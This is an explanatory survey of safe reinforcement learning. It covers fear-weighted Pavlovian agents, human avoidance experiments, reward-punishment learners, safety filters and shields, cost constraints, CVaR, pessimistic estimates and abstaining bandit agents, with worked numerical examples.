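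In the T-maze, the fear signal made the agent give up reward. The left arm led to a reward of +0.1 and the right arm to +1, but even the safest path to the right caused at least 0.5 in pain. After pain and discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and a purely instrumental agent reached the two goals about equally often. As the fixed weight rose, the agent went right less often. It also learned less about the right arm, because the value of the larger reward no longer spread back through squares that the agent rarely visited. This resembles the false optimism in the Dayan and Huys model, but here the agent underestimates a reward rather than a danger.

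Mahajan and colleagues regard the T-maze result as a benefit because the agent softly limits its losses even when a larger gain would follow. Judged by the reward function alone, this behavior is a small mistake. It counts as safety only if pain matters more than the reward function reflects. They tested only fixed weights in this maze, so the result does not show whether the flexible agent would also turn down the larger reward.

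The comparison between fixed and flexible weights favors the flexible ones. Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best αΩ and κ for each maze, using a score that combined pain and steps, but compared the result with fixed weights of only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A fixed weight tuned as carefully might have come closer to the flexible agent's performance. They report that each maze had its own best fixed weight, and that the flexible agent's results held for settings near the chosen ones. They make what they call a modest claim, that some values of αΩ and κ ease the trade-off between safety and efficiency. An engineer cannot search for those values in a new environment if the agent must avoid harm the first time it enters.

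### People and virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people adjust their fear in this way by showing 28 volunteers jellyfish of four colors in a virtual-reality headset. On each of 240 trials, the volunteer had to touch the jellyfish or pull their hand back. For one color, touching avoided an electric shock 80% of the time, while pulling back led to one 80% of the time. For another color, these probabilities were reversed. For the other two colors, the chance of a shock was 50% for either action during the first half of the experiment. In the second half, touching became the better response to one of these two colors, and pulling back became the better response to the other.

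The volunteers learned the task, receiving 89 shocks on average compared with the 120 expected from guessing. If fear works as the model assumes, they should have pulled back too often and touched too slowly, and both effects should have faded once all four jellyfish became controllable. The direct measures of choice and reaction time did not confirm this. In the first half, the bias toward withdrawing narrowly missed statistical significance for choices (p = 0.0504) and missed it by more for reaction times (p = 0.09). The bias did not decline significantly in either choices (p = 0.76) or reaction times (p = 0.15). Mahajan and colleagues argue that these measures are noisy because they do not separate fearful withdrawals from random ones, and because people had a general tendency to reach out.

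They then fitted four models to the data and scored each on how well it was likely to predict new choices. A lower score is better.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a constant bias for or against touching | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With that bias and a fixed fear weight | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With that bias and a flexible fear weight | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

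The constant bias made the largest difference, and a fixed fear weight added little. Making the weight flexible improved the score by another 84 points for choices and 91 for choices and reaction times together. This is the main evidence that people adjust their fear as the model proposes.

Practice could also explain the improvement. In the model, ω multiplies fear and 1 − ω multiplies the instrumental values, so when ω falls, people also follow what they have learned more consistently. The flexible model would therefore fit better if volunteers became less erratic with practice, even if their fear never changed. The other three models don't allow for such a change. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so its effects are hard to separate from those of practice. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include jellyfish that became less predictable. The task also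 had no rewards, so it could not test whether people trade reward for safety as the agent did in the mazes.

### The standing gamble with a fear signal

In the running example, the instrumental learner values the gamble at +0.4 and withdrawing at 0. The punishment value is the expected harm, 0.5. Accepting the gamble scores (1 − ω) × 0.4 and withdrawing scores ω × 0.5, so withdrawing scores higher when the weight ω exceeds 0.44. At 0.42, where ω settled in the main maze, the scores are 0.23 for accepting and 0.21 for withdrawing, and an agent with any randomness in its choices would accept only slightly more often than it withdrew.

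The flexible rule gives a very different weight here. An agent that knows the gamble's value has a prediction error of +0.6 after a win and −5.4 after a loss, so the average size of its errors is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 1.08. With κ at 6.5, ω goes straight to its maximum of 1 and the agent withdraws. To keep the average weight below 0.44, κ would have to be less than 0.41. Mahajan and colleagues had to tune κ for each maze because the same setting that produces moderate caution when a loss is 0.1 produces complete withdrawal when it is 5.

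The withdrawal does not last, however. Each time the agent withdraws, it is neither punished nor surprised, so both Vp and Ω shrink. If it always takes the higher-scoring option, it withdraws for 33 rounds and then accepts, although it has learned nothing new about the gamble. If it wins, ω returns to 1 and the agent withdraws for another two rounds, because good surprises raise Ω just as bad ones do. Returning to the gamble allows the agent to correct an unlucky first impression. But its caution fades because it avoids the gamble, as it did in the version of the 2008 model where each stop made a state look safer.

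This conflicts with part of the case for a separate punishment learner. Mahajan and colleagues describe the learner as a memory of punishment that larger rewards cannot erase, which is true because Vp does not depend on rewards. In their reply to reviewers, they added that successful avoidance does not overwrite this memory either. Under their learning rule it does, because Vp measures the punishment that follows from the agent's current behavior, so it falls when the agent successfully avoids punishment.

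### Would a larger penalty do the same?

The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments alongside an early version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*. The overall assessment was favorable, but one reviewer argued that the agent is not strictly safe, because a large enough reward would lead it to its death. The reviewer suggested cutting off any plan that crosses a fixed threshold of harm, as people appeared to do in the planning experiment by Huys and colleagues. The reviewer also expected an ordinary Q-learner with larger punishments to behave in much the same way, which would make the second learner unnecessary.

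The standing example supports both objections. Let G be the expected gain from the gamble, 0.9, and H the expected harm, 0.5. The agent withdraws if (1 − ω)(G − H) is less than ωH, which simplifies to:

G < H / (1 − ω)

For a single choice like this one, with a fixed weight and a harmless way out, the fear signal has the same effect as multiplying every punishment by 1/(1 − ω). A weight of 0.5 doubles punishments and a weight of 0.9 multiplies them by ten. The agent accepts once the prize rises from 1 to 1.12 at a weight of 0.5, or to about 5.6 at a weight of 0.9. Only an agent with a weight of 1 refuses every prize, however large, because it ignores rewards entirely.

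Mahajan and colleagues replied that the fear signal protects against large rewards "up to a point", and left cutting off plans to future work because their agent does not plan ahead. They gave up the claim that a separate fear system is necessary. They now suggest the fear system may be how the brain becomes more sensitive to punishment, since researchers know much more about the brain circuits for Pavlovian fear than about any circuit that scales punishments up. They did not add the comparison with an ordinary Q-learner, and the reviewer noted this again after reading the revised version.

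*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the single-learner approach some theoretical support. It proves that, under suitable conditions, a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the best controller also a safe one, and that increasing the penalty further does not worsen the controller's performance on its task. But the required penalty is often impossible to calculate. The proof also concerns a controller that has already found the best policy, whereas the fear signal is mainly meant to reduce harm while the agent is still learning.

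A second learner has one practical advantage over a larger penalty. The instrumental learner still learns from the true reward, so a designer can lower ω later without retraining the agent on a new reward function. Inflated punishments would distort every value the agent has learned. The advantage is limited because, as in the T-maze, the agent will have poor estimates for places that fear kept it from visiting.

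### Surprise, unfamiliarity and control

Agents in these simulations start with no caution because Mahajan and colleagues set Ω, and therefore ω, to zero, seeing no principled way to choose another value. In the main maze, stepping on a painful square for the first time raises ω by only about 0.04. Reaching the goal for the first time produces a prediction error of +1 and raises ω by up to 0.39. The early caution in the results is therefore a response to the agent's first surprises, especially its first successes.

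Even a high starting weight ω would not make the agent careful in an unfamiliar place, because Vp also starts at zero and the product of the two is therefore zero. If the agent begins the standing gamble with ten wins in a row, its punishment value stays at zero throughout, and it withdraws only after it has been punished. Gray's behavioral inhibition system, by contrast, responds to novelty itself. Mahajan and colleagues mention that starting punishment values above zero might solve this problem by making new places look threatening. They cite evidence that a region at the tail of the striatum does something similar in mice, causing the mice to avoid novel objects.

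Another reviewer raised a related problem with the pretraining, which is that an agent would have to encounter a lot of danger before it could learn which moves count as withdrawing. Mahajan and colleagues answered that animals have already evolved this reflex, and that an agent that learned it during the task produced similar results. A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to supply the reflex or let the robot learn it in a simulator. The pain totals in the mazes cover only the 1,000 episodes after pretraining.

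Controllability may also be a better signal than surprise for deciding when a reflex should take over. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed that the brain relies more on Pavlovian responses when its actions seem to make little difference to outcomes. In their model, a Pavlovian predictor estimates the chance of reward from the cue alone, and an instrumental predictor estimates it from the cue and the action together. The weight on the Pavlovian predictor is the probability, given the evidence so far, that outcomes do not depend on actions. Suppose the two predictors start with equal weight, and the Pavlovian one puts the chance of reward at 50% while the instrumental one puts it at 75%. The Pavlovian weight then falls to 40% if the reward comes and rises to 67% if it doesn't.

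The instrumental predictor learns a separate value for every action, so it needs more data and can fit noise. The simpler Pavlovian predictor is more reliable when actions make no difference, but if they matter, the instrumental predictor always predicts better given enough data. In the version of this model that fitted people's behavior best, the Pavlovian weight started at 62%, so the model relies on its reflexes most when it has little experience, unlike the agent in the mazes.

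Dorfman and Gershman tested the model in two online experiments, analyzing data from 185 people in one and 129 in the other. Colored shapes called for either pressing a key or not pressing it, and the correct response earned a reward 75% of the time. They changed how much control people had by adding a third shape, for which pressing was rewarded either 80% or 50% of the time. People are generally better at learning to press for a reward than at learning to hold back for one. This bias was stronger when people had less control, and it faded with practice. The effect of control was small in both experiments, and neither included punishment. The reflex that took over in this task was a tendency to act, so falling back on reflexes when control is low makes an agent more cautious only if its reflex is to withdraw.

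In the standing gamble, the rule based on surprise gives fear a high weight because the outcomes never stop being surprising. A rule based on control would give fear a low weight and let the agent accept the gamble, because the agent can always avoid the loss by not acting. Mahajan and colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and they cite a study suggesting that controllability matters more than predictability. They prefer their measure because it is simple enough for mazes with many steps and, unlike Dorfman and Gershman's, stays stable when the amount of control does not change.

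Neither rule depends directly on how severe a loss would be. Surprise reflects the size of a loss only when the loss is unexpected, so a lever that always gives a severe shock soon stops producing prediction errors, though by then the instrumental learner should already avoid it. A rare disaster in a place where nothing has gone wrong for a long time is harder to handle, because both Ω and Vp will have shrunk and the fear signal will be weakest just before it is needed.

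### Learning from the worst case

*Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduced MaxPain, an older design that avoids the problem of fading fear. One learner works out what to do, and a separate punishment learner works out what not to do. The punishment learner assumes that the agent will take the most painful action available at every later step.

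Suppose a corridor leads to a room with two exits, one harmless and one with a shock of −5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an ordinary Q-learner gives the corridor a value of 0, because its estimate is based on the agent taking the harmless exit. MaxPain's punishment learner gives it a value of −4.5. The punishment learner of Mahajan and colleagues falls in between, with a punishment value of 0.45 if the agent takes the wrong exit one time in ten, and this value drops to zero as the agent learns to take the right one. MaxPain's value stays negative because it does not depend on what the agent usually does. MaxPain also gives negative values to every other place from which the agent could reach harm, including places where a competent agent is in little danger, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give these values.

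Elfwing and Seymour found that MaxPain made early learning safer in a grid maze and in a version of a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The advantage may not carry over to every task. *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) compared MaxPain with a different two-part learner and reports that MaxPain played a game poorly.

In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) tried to make the approach suitable for robots. They replaced the strict worst case with an adjustable setting that runs from the best action through the average to the worst. In two small test environments with no positive rewards, information about punishment spread properly to earlier states only when the setting leaned toward the worst action. An agent that avoids pain also collects few examples of it, so the punishment learner has little to learn from. Wang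 and Uchibe therefore kept two stores of experience and put the moves that a pain-seeking agent would be likely to make into the store for the punishment learner.

The two learners in these designs influence each other only when the agent combines them to choose an action. In Wang and Uchibe (2026), *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, each learner also uses the other's preferences as a starting point for its own, so the reward learner leans toward actions that avoid pain while it is still learning which actions earn reward. In a small maze, however, the reward learner became overconfident early in training, which kept information about punishment from spreading, and the agent took risky shortcuts. Mixing some random preference into each starting point fixed the problem.

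Wang and Uchibe tested this version on a simulated wheeled robot that used a camera and a laser scanner to navigate three mazes. The robot received a reward of +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. Over five runs, a standard deep Q-learner with a single value estimate took the longest paths and collided most often. Their earlier method, with two separate learners, reduced collisions quickly at the start of training but was inconsistent in the hardest maze. The new version learned slightly more slowly at first, but its collision rate became steadier. They tuned its settings for these experiments but used the best settings from previous studies for the older methods, so part of the improvement may come from tuning.

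The robot still had to collide with walls to learn about them. Wang and Uchibe therefore distinguish their approach from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent the failures their agents learn from.

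## Safety filters and pessimistic choice

The fear signal in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* is one term in a weighted sum, so a large enough reward usually outweighs it. Engineers often place the inhibition after the choice instead. A separate program, called a safety filter, checks the agent's proposed action against a safety condition and, if the action fails, replaces it with the closest one that passes. The monitors described in the second section, which overrode simulated spacecraft, did a similar job. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter as an artificial version of response inhibition, the human ability to hold back a habitual response and make a more suitable one.

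### A filter that responds to risk

Lederer and colleagues train two policies. The task policy maximizes reward and ignores safety. The backup policy ignores reward and minimizes D, the expected discounted total of a cost that is high in every unsafe state. An unsafe state therefore always has a high D, and every state with a D below some ceiling, D_max, is safe. At each step the filter picks:

the action closest to the proposed one for which R(D(next state)) ≤ d

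The limit d is somewhat lower than D_max. D assumes that the backup policy takes over from the next state onward, so the filter in effect checks that this policy could still keep the agent safe after the action.

The next state is uncertain, partly because of noise and partly because nobody knows exactly how the system behaves. R turns the possible values of D into a single number:

R(D) = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × D))

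When β is close to zero, R is the ordinary average. As β grows, R moves toward the worst case. Suppose a loss in the standing example gives a D of 5 and a win gives a D of 0. R is then about 0.5 for a very small β, 2.8 for a β of 1 and 4.5 for a β of 5. With a limit of 1, the filter allows the gamble when β is below about 0.3 and blocks it when β is higher. The size of the prize makes no difference because the condition does not include reward.

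Lederer and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds, the chance of leaving the region below D_max in one step is at most exp(−β(D_max − d)). With D_max − d = 1 and β = 5, this bound is 0.7% per step, which guarantees only a 51% chance of staying in the region for 100 steps. With β = 10, the guarantee rises to 99.5%. But a higher β also makes the condition harder to meet, and above a critical value no action meets it, which leaves the controller, in their words, "too phobic to act".

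The proof assumes that the engineer has a correct probability distribution over the ways the system might behave, that some policy can bring the cost down quickly enough, and that training finds the best backup policy. Lederer and colleagues consider these assumptions mild because standard statistical methods can estimate such a distribution from data. However, a distribution estimated from past data is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs a filter.

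They tested the filter on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot earned reward for speed but had a speed limit of 2, and its body mass was uncertain. The backup policy's cost rose with forward speed, which encouraged it to run backward. Raising β or lowering d reduced both speed-limit violations and reward. At the loosest settings, the filtered robot broke the limit about as often as an unfiltered one but earned much less, so it was probably breaking the limit by a smaller margin. Violations remained because the program treated the condition as a strong preference rather than a strict requirement, so that the robot could recover after a violation. The proof therefore does not cover the experiment. The experiment was also small, with three runs of 100 steps for each setting.

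### Filters built from a model

If the engineer knows the equations of motion, a control barrier function can supply the safety condition. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, write the motion as f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the action, and give the condition as:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The function h measures the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The first term is the margin's rate of change. The second, α(h), sets how fast the margin may shrink, and it falls to zero at the edge. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall, the robot controls its speed directly, and α(h) is half of h. The robot may then approach at up to 5 meters per second from 10 meters away, but only 1 meter per second from 2 meters away.

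A suitable h is hard to find for most machines. A car needs time to brake, for example, so its distance from the wall alone doesn't determine whether it can still stop. Yun and colleagues avoid searching for one by simulating a learned backup policy from the present state. The state counts as safe if the policy would reach a small region, already proved safe, within a set time and without breaking a limit. A badly trained backup policy shrinks the set of states that count as safe, but the guarantee still holds.

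This is an advantage over the filter of Lederer and colleagues, where an error in the learned D could let a dangerous action through. Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle quickly without hitting anything. A filter that simulated the backup policy until the car was safely at rest allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of danger allowed some violations, though fewer than the two methods without a filter did.

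For a system with a limited number of states, such as a board game, engineers use a shield. A shield starts from the lowest achievable probability of ending up in an unsafe state:

risk(s) = 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The shield permits only choices that keep the risk within a budget. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the shield so that it leaves the agent's choice unchanged whenever that choice is permitted. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which the budget covers the whole run. If a loss in the standing example counts as unsafe and the budget is 19%, the agent may accept the gamble twice and must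 always decline after that, because the chance of at least one loss in two tries is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that builds the shield and connects it to standard training programs, but the user still has to specify a model of the environment, including the probabilities.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process does without a model. The engineer adds a cost signal, c, alongside the reward, r, and sets a limit, C, on its expected total:

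maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ C

Suppose that each loss in the standing example has a cost of 1 and the average cost is limited to 0.05 per round. The best policy is then to accept the gamble at random half of the time. This policy meets the limit exactly but still takes a loss of 5 about once every twenty rounds. Oh et al. object to this kind of limit because it permits rare catastrophes as long as the average cost is low enough.

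The most common way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ × cost from the reward. It raises the multiplier λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when below. In the standing example the gamble is worth 0.4 − 0.1λ, so the agent accepts whenever λ is below 4 and declines whenever λ is above 4. Training can swing between the two. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that, on one simulated driving task, the standard method had a violation rate of 90% during training, while a version designed to dampen the swings had a rate of 50%.

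Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a limit above zero on safety violations makes no sense when every violation is a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero for eleven methods, including their own, and tested them on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. On the four hardest navigation tasks, the safest method completed 84% to 93% of episodes without a violation but earned negative reward on all four. Their own method earned positive reward on all four but completed only 66% to 79% of episodes safely. They recommend adding a safeguard when such an agent is deployed.

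Yun and colleagues compared these approaches with filters on two tasks in which the agent's assigned path led out of the safe region. The tasks were driving along a winding path without leaving a lane and flying a drone through a loop under a low ceiling. The team trained each method ten times and tested it on 10,000 episodes in total.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
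|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit, Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Expected-cost limit, constrained updates | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Small penalty, no filter | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty, no filter | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Standard barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Filter with learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

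The filter with a learned backup policy followed the path best among the methods that were always safe. It used the exact equations of motion, which engineers rarely have for a real machine. The large penalty did surprisingly well without these equations, and its worst violation in the drone task was 4 millimeters.

### The worst fifth of outcomes

An engineer can also keep a single reward signal and change what the agent maximizes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For the worst 20% in the standing example, half of that share consists of losses and half of wins:

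CVaR(20%) = (0.1 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1) / 0.2 = −2

The mean is still +0.4, but an agent that maximizes this CVaR compares −2 with 0 and does not act. The gamble's CVaR is 1 − 0.6/α for any α of at least 10%, so the agent refuses when α is below 60% and accepts when it is above. At an α of 20%, the agent would accept if the prize were more than 5, but at 10% or less it would refuse the gamble however large the prize, because the CVaR then averages only losses.

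The agent's choice also depends on whether it applies the criterion to each round or to the total. Over 100 rounds, if no loss ends the game early, wins and losses largely balance out, and the average over the worst fifth of totals is about +14. An agent that applies the criterion to the total therefore accepts the gamble every time.

Training on the tail is slow because most of the data lies outside it. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains that the usual method updates the policy using only the worst runs, so with an α of 5% it discards 95 of every 100. That work and *Return Capping* (2025) propose ways to learn from all of the runs. Measuring the tail of a finished policy also takes many samples. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, point out that policies with similar average rewards can differ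 sharply in their rare failures, and work out which parts of a process to sample most. In the running example, twenty tries have a 12% chance of including no loss, in which case the estimated CVaR would be +1, the same as for an action with no risk.

### Pessimism about poorly known actions

CVaR guards against bad luck when the agent knows the odds. A pessimistic value estimate guards against not knowing them, by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the agent gathers data:

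pessimistic value = estimated value − k × s/√n

Here s is the spread of the outcomes, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and k sets the degree of pessimism. The penalty is largest for the least familiar actions, unlike the pessimism of a low discount factor. With a k of 2 and a spread of 1.8, an agent that has correctly estimated the gamble at +0.4 from ten tries values it at −0.74 and refuses. It would accept after 82 tries. Neural networks do not keep a count for every action, so engineers use substitutes. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of data, lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data.

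The formula fails if the agent also has to estimate the spread. After ten wins in a row, the estimated spread is zero, so the penalty disappears and the gamble looks like a certain +1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a confidence interval for each probability and building the shield for the worst case within it. After ten wins, a 95% interval still allows for a 31% chance of loss, which would make the gamble worth −0.85. The upper limit is 17.6% after ten losses in 100 tries, which still makes the gamble look slightly bad, and 15% after twenty losses in 200 tries, which makes it acceptable.

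They tested this robust shield in three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield built from the plain estimates often fell short of the required safety probability when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met the requirement whenever they could build it, but in one version of Pac-Man, small samples left too much uncertainty to do so. It led to less reward than the plain shield when data was scarce, but its results approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as data accumulated. Each result comes from three training runs with 15 test episodes each, which is too few to measure a small probability of failure, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

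No amount of safe experience proves that an accident is impossible. After 1,000 tries without a loss, the interval still includes a loss probability of about 0.4%. The method therefore requires prior knowledge of which events are possible, or of how rare the rarest one can be. It also needs samples of dangerous actions, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take from a simulator. A pessimistic agent that learns only by acting would refuse the gamble and never collect the 82 tries it needs before accepting. For this reason, pessimism is best suited to agents that learn from existing data, and agents that have to explore often add a bonus for unfamiliar actions instead.

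### Filters and fear compared

With a correct model, a filter or shield can guarantee safety, while a constrained agent can guarantee only that harm stays within a limit on average. A tail criterion, a pessimistic value estimate or a fear signal only makes harm less likely. For a single choice, a fixed fear weight has the same effect as a larger penalty, so the two penalty rows in the table are the closest available comparison of fear with filters. They suggest that a strong enough fear signal could come close to a filter's safety record. But the small penalty failed badly, and without a simulator, an engineer could find a large enough penalty only by watching the agent fail.

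A fear-biased agent needs no prior knowledge beyond a punishment signal and a withdrawal reflex, but it has to be punished to learn. A constrained agent likewise learns which actions are unsafe by taking them. A filter can prevent the first accident, but only if someone has already described what counts as unsafe and how the agent's actions could lead to it. The engineer may have to get that description from a simulator or from earlier accidents.

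Filters also limit what the agent learns about the actions they block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing. If the highest safe speed is 5, a filter turns proposals of 6 and 60 into the same action with the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the milder one. Penalizing larger corrections more heavily, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did with drones, gives the agent a reason. Markgraf and colleagues found that this penalty improved results on most of their four tasks, but it teaches the agent only how far its proposal was from a safe action, not what the proposal would have caused. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained drone controller, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. Filtering a controller that had trained without the filter kept every episode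 safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse.

A shield that learns its model during use has a related difficulty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the agent must sometimes try actions the shield would block to learn whether the shield is too strict, which makes exploration less safe. A fear-biased agent has a milder version of this trade-off. Its choices are partly random, so it occasionally takes a feared action, which causes some pain but lets it learn from the result.

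Caution can also keep an animal from learning that something is safe. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, used CVaR to model 26 mice that had found a new object in a familiar arena. The object was harmless, but nine of the mice only approached it cautiously, with their tails behind them. In the model, danger increases with the length of a visit, and a timid mouse leaves before it can discover that longer visits are safe. After ten visits it has barely changed its estimate of the danger, whereas a brave mouse, which stays longer, has lowered its estimate almost to zero. Shen and Dayan could not tell from the behavior whether a timid mouse expected more danger or gave more weight to the worst outcomes. The remedy would differ, since evidence that the object is safe should reassure a mouse that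 overestimates the danger but may do little for one that estimates it correctly and is averse to risk.

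## An agent that may decline to act

A safety filter can prevent the first accident only if someone has already described the danger. Suppose nobody has, and an agent must press one of two buttons it knows nothing about. One gives a reward of 1 in every later round and the other gives 0, and the agent cannot go back. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* uses this example to show that no single agent can do well in every environment, because whichever button it prefers is the wrong one in some possible environment. Choosing at random loses an average of 500 in reward over 1,000 rounds compared with pressing the right button. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Heaven or Hell problem.

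One response, suggested in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, is to count pressing the wrong button as a single mistake instead of 1,000 lost rewards, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell would then count as successful, because every choice there is as good as any other. This standard is no use for irreversible errors, and without it a guarantee needs an extra assumption. Researchers have assumed that the agent can recover from any error, knows something about the danger beforehand, or can ask a mentor for help.

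### What the agent knows at the start

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act. In each round, the agent sees an input, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It then either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier. The average reward for committing is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. This reflects high-stakes settings, where gains tend to be limited but losses may not be. The agent observes a reward only when it commits, and that reward includes random noise.

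The agent starts with some knowledge of where it is safe to commit. Abstaining never does harm. The origin represents fully familiar situations, and an input's distance from it measures how unfamiliar the input is. Committing has a positive average reward at the origin, and this average changes by at most L per unit of distance (Lipschitz continuity). The inputs come independently from one fixed distribution.

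These assumptions limit the harm from committing, even before the agent has tried anything. If the reward is above zero at the origin and L is 1, an agent that commits at a distance of 7 from the origin cannot lose more than 7 on average, though at a distance of 1,000 it could lose nearly 1,000.

Regret here is the total reward the agent loses, on average, compared with one that knows the value of committing for every input and commits only where it is positive. Liaw and Plaut want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the loss per round approaches zero. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most 1 per round, or T in total.

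### Why caution is necessary, and where it fails

Standard bandit algorithms, which learn by repeatedly choosing among a few actions, usually begin by trying each action once. Here, committing even once can make the average regret infinite. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. An agent that commits in the first round has a regret of at least L × distance − 1, so its average regret is also infinite. Later rounds cannot reduce the total, because regret in a round is never negative.

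The same argument covers an agent that commits first with some fixed probability, or that waits a fixed number of rounds and then commits regardless of the input. The loss in any single run is still finite, and the result holds only if the inputs' average distance is infinite. If distances follow a bell curve, the expected loss from committing once regardless of the input is finite.

Caution cannot always solve the problem, though. Suppose T is 1,000, L is 1 and every input lies at a distance of 1,000. In one possible world, committing always gives 1. In another, it gives 1 − 1,000 = −999. The agent sees only zeros until it commits, so it has the same probability, p, of ever committing in both worlds. In the good world, the agent has a probability of 1 − p of never committing, which would result in a regret of 1,000, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p) × 1,000. In the bad world, its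 expected regret is at least p × 999. The two add up to at least 999, so at least one is 499.5 or more. If the distance grows along with T, so does this minimum, and no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

Liaw and Plaut conclude that an agent in this position should always abstain, but regret alone is not enough to show this. With L at 1 and little noise, an agent that commits once, and stops if the result is terrible, has a worst-case regret of 999, about the same as the 1,000 of an agent that always abstains. Abstaining is better only if one loss of 999 is worse than a thousand missed gains of 1. It usually is when the loss is irreversible, but the two count about equally toward regret.

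### A trusted region divided into bins

The algorithm that Liaw and Plaut propose always abstains when an input is farther from the origin than ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. This trusted radius is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. Inside it, the algorithm divides the space into bins of width w = T^(−1/(n+2)), which are intervals if the input is one number and squares if it is two. The agent commits in every bin at first and keeps an average of the rewards it observes there. It abstains in a bin for good once the upper estimate of the bin's value is negative:

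observed mean + γ(k) + L√n × w < 0

The last term is the most that the value of committing can differ between two points in the same bin. The middle term allows for bad luck and shrinks as k, the number of commits in the bin, increases:

γ(k) = √((nL²w² + σ²) × ln(2T⁴) / (c × k))

Here σ measures the noise and c is a constant the paper leaves unspecified. In a bin the agent has never tried, γ is infinite, so the agent commits.

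Take T = 1,000, n = 1, L = 1, σ = 0.1 and c = 1. The bins are then 0.1 wide, and about 140 of them cover the trusted region. The expression nL²w² + σ² equals 0.02 and ln(2T⁴) is 28.3, so γ(k) is 0.753/√k. In a bin where the observed mean stays at −0.5, the agent does the following:

| Commits so far | γ(k) | Upper estimate | Next decision in this bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 | +0.353 | commit |
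| 2 | 0.532 | +0.132 | commit |
| 3 | 0.435 | +0.035 | commit |
| 4 | 0.376 | −0.024 | abstain for good |

The agent loses 2 in total before it rules out the bin. Setting the constant c to 1 is generous, since the usual inequality for noise of this kind supports only 1/2, and at 1/2 the agent would need eight commits. Milder harm takes longer to detect. With c at 1, the agent needs 57 commits to rule out a bin with an observed mean of −0.2, losing 11.4 in total, but only one commit if the mean is −2. It never rules out a bin whose observed mean stays above −0.1, but it loses little each time it commits there.

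### The price in regret

The bin width, w, is a compromise. Narrow bins are more accurate, but there are more of them, and the agent has to test each one separately. Ruling out a bin with a value of −μ takes roughly 1/μ² commits, each of which loses μ, for a total loss of about 1/μ. Among the bins the agent can rule out, this loss is largest when μ is close to w. The number of bins grows as 1/wⁿ, so testing them all loses about 1/wⁿ⁺¹. Bins too close to zero to rule out lose up to about w in every round, or w × T in total. These two losses are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)).

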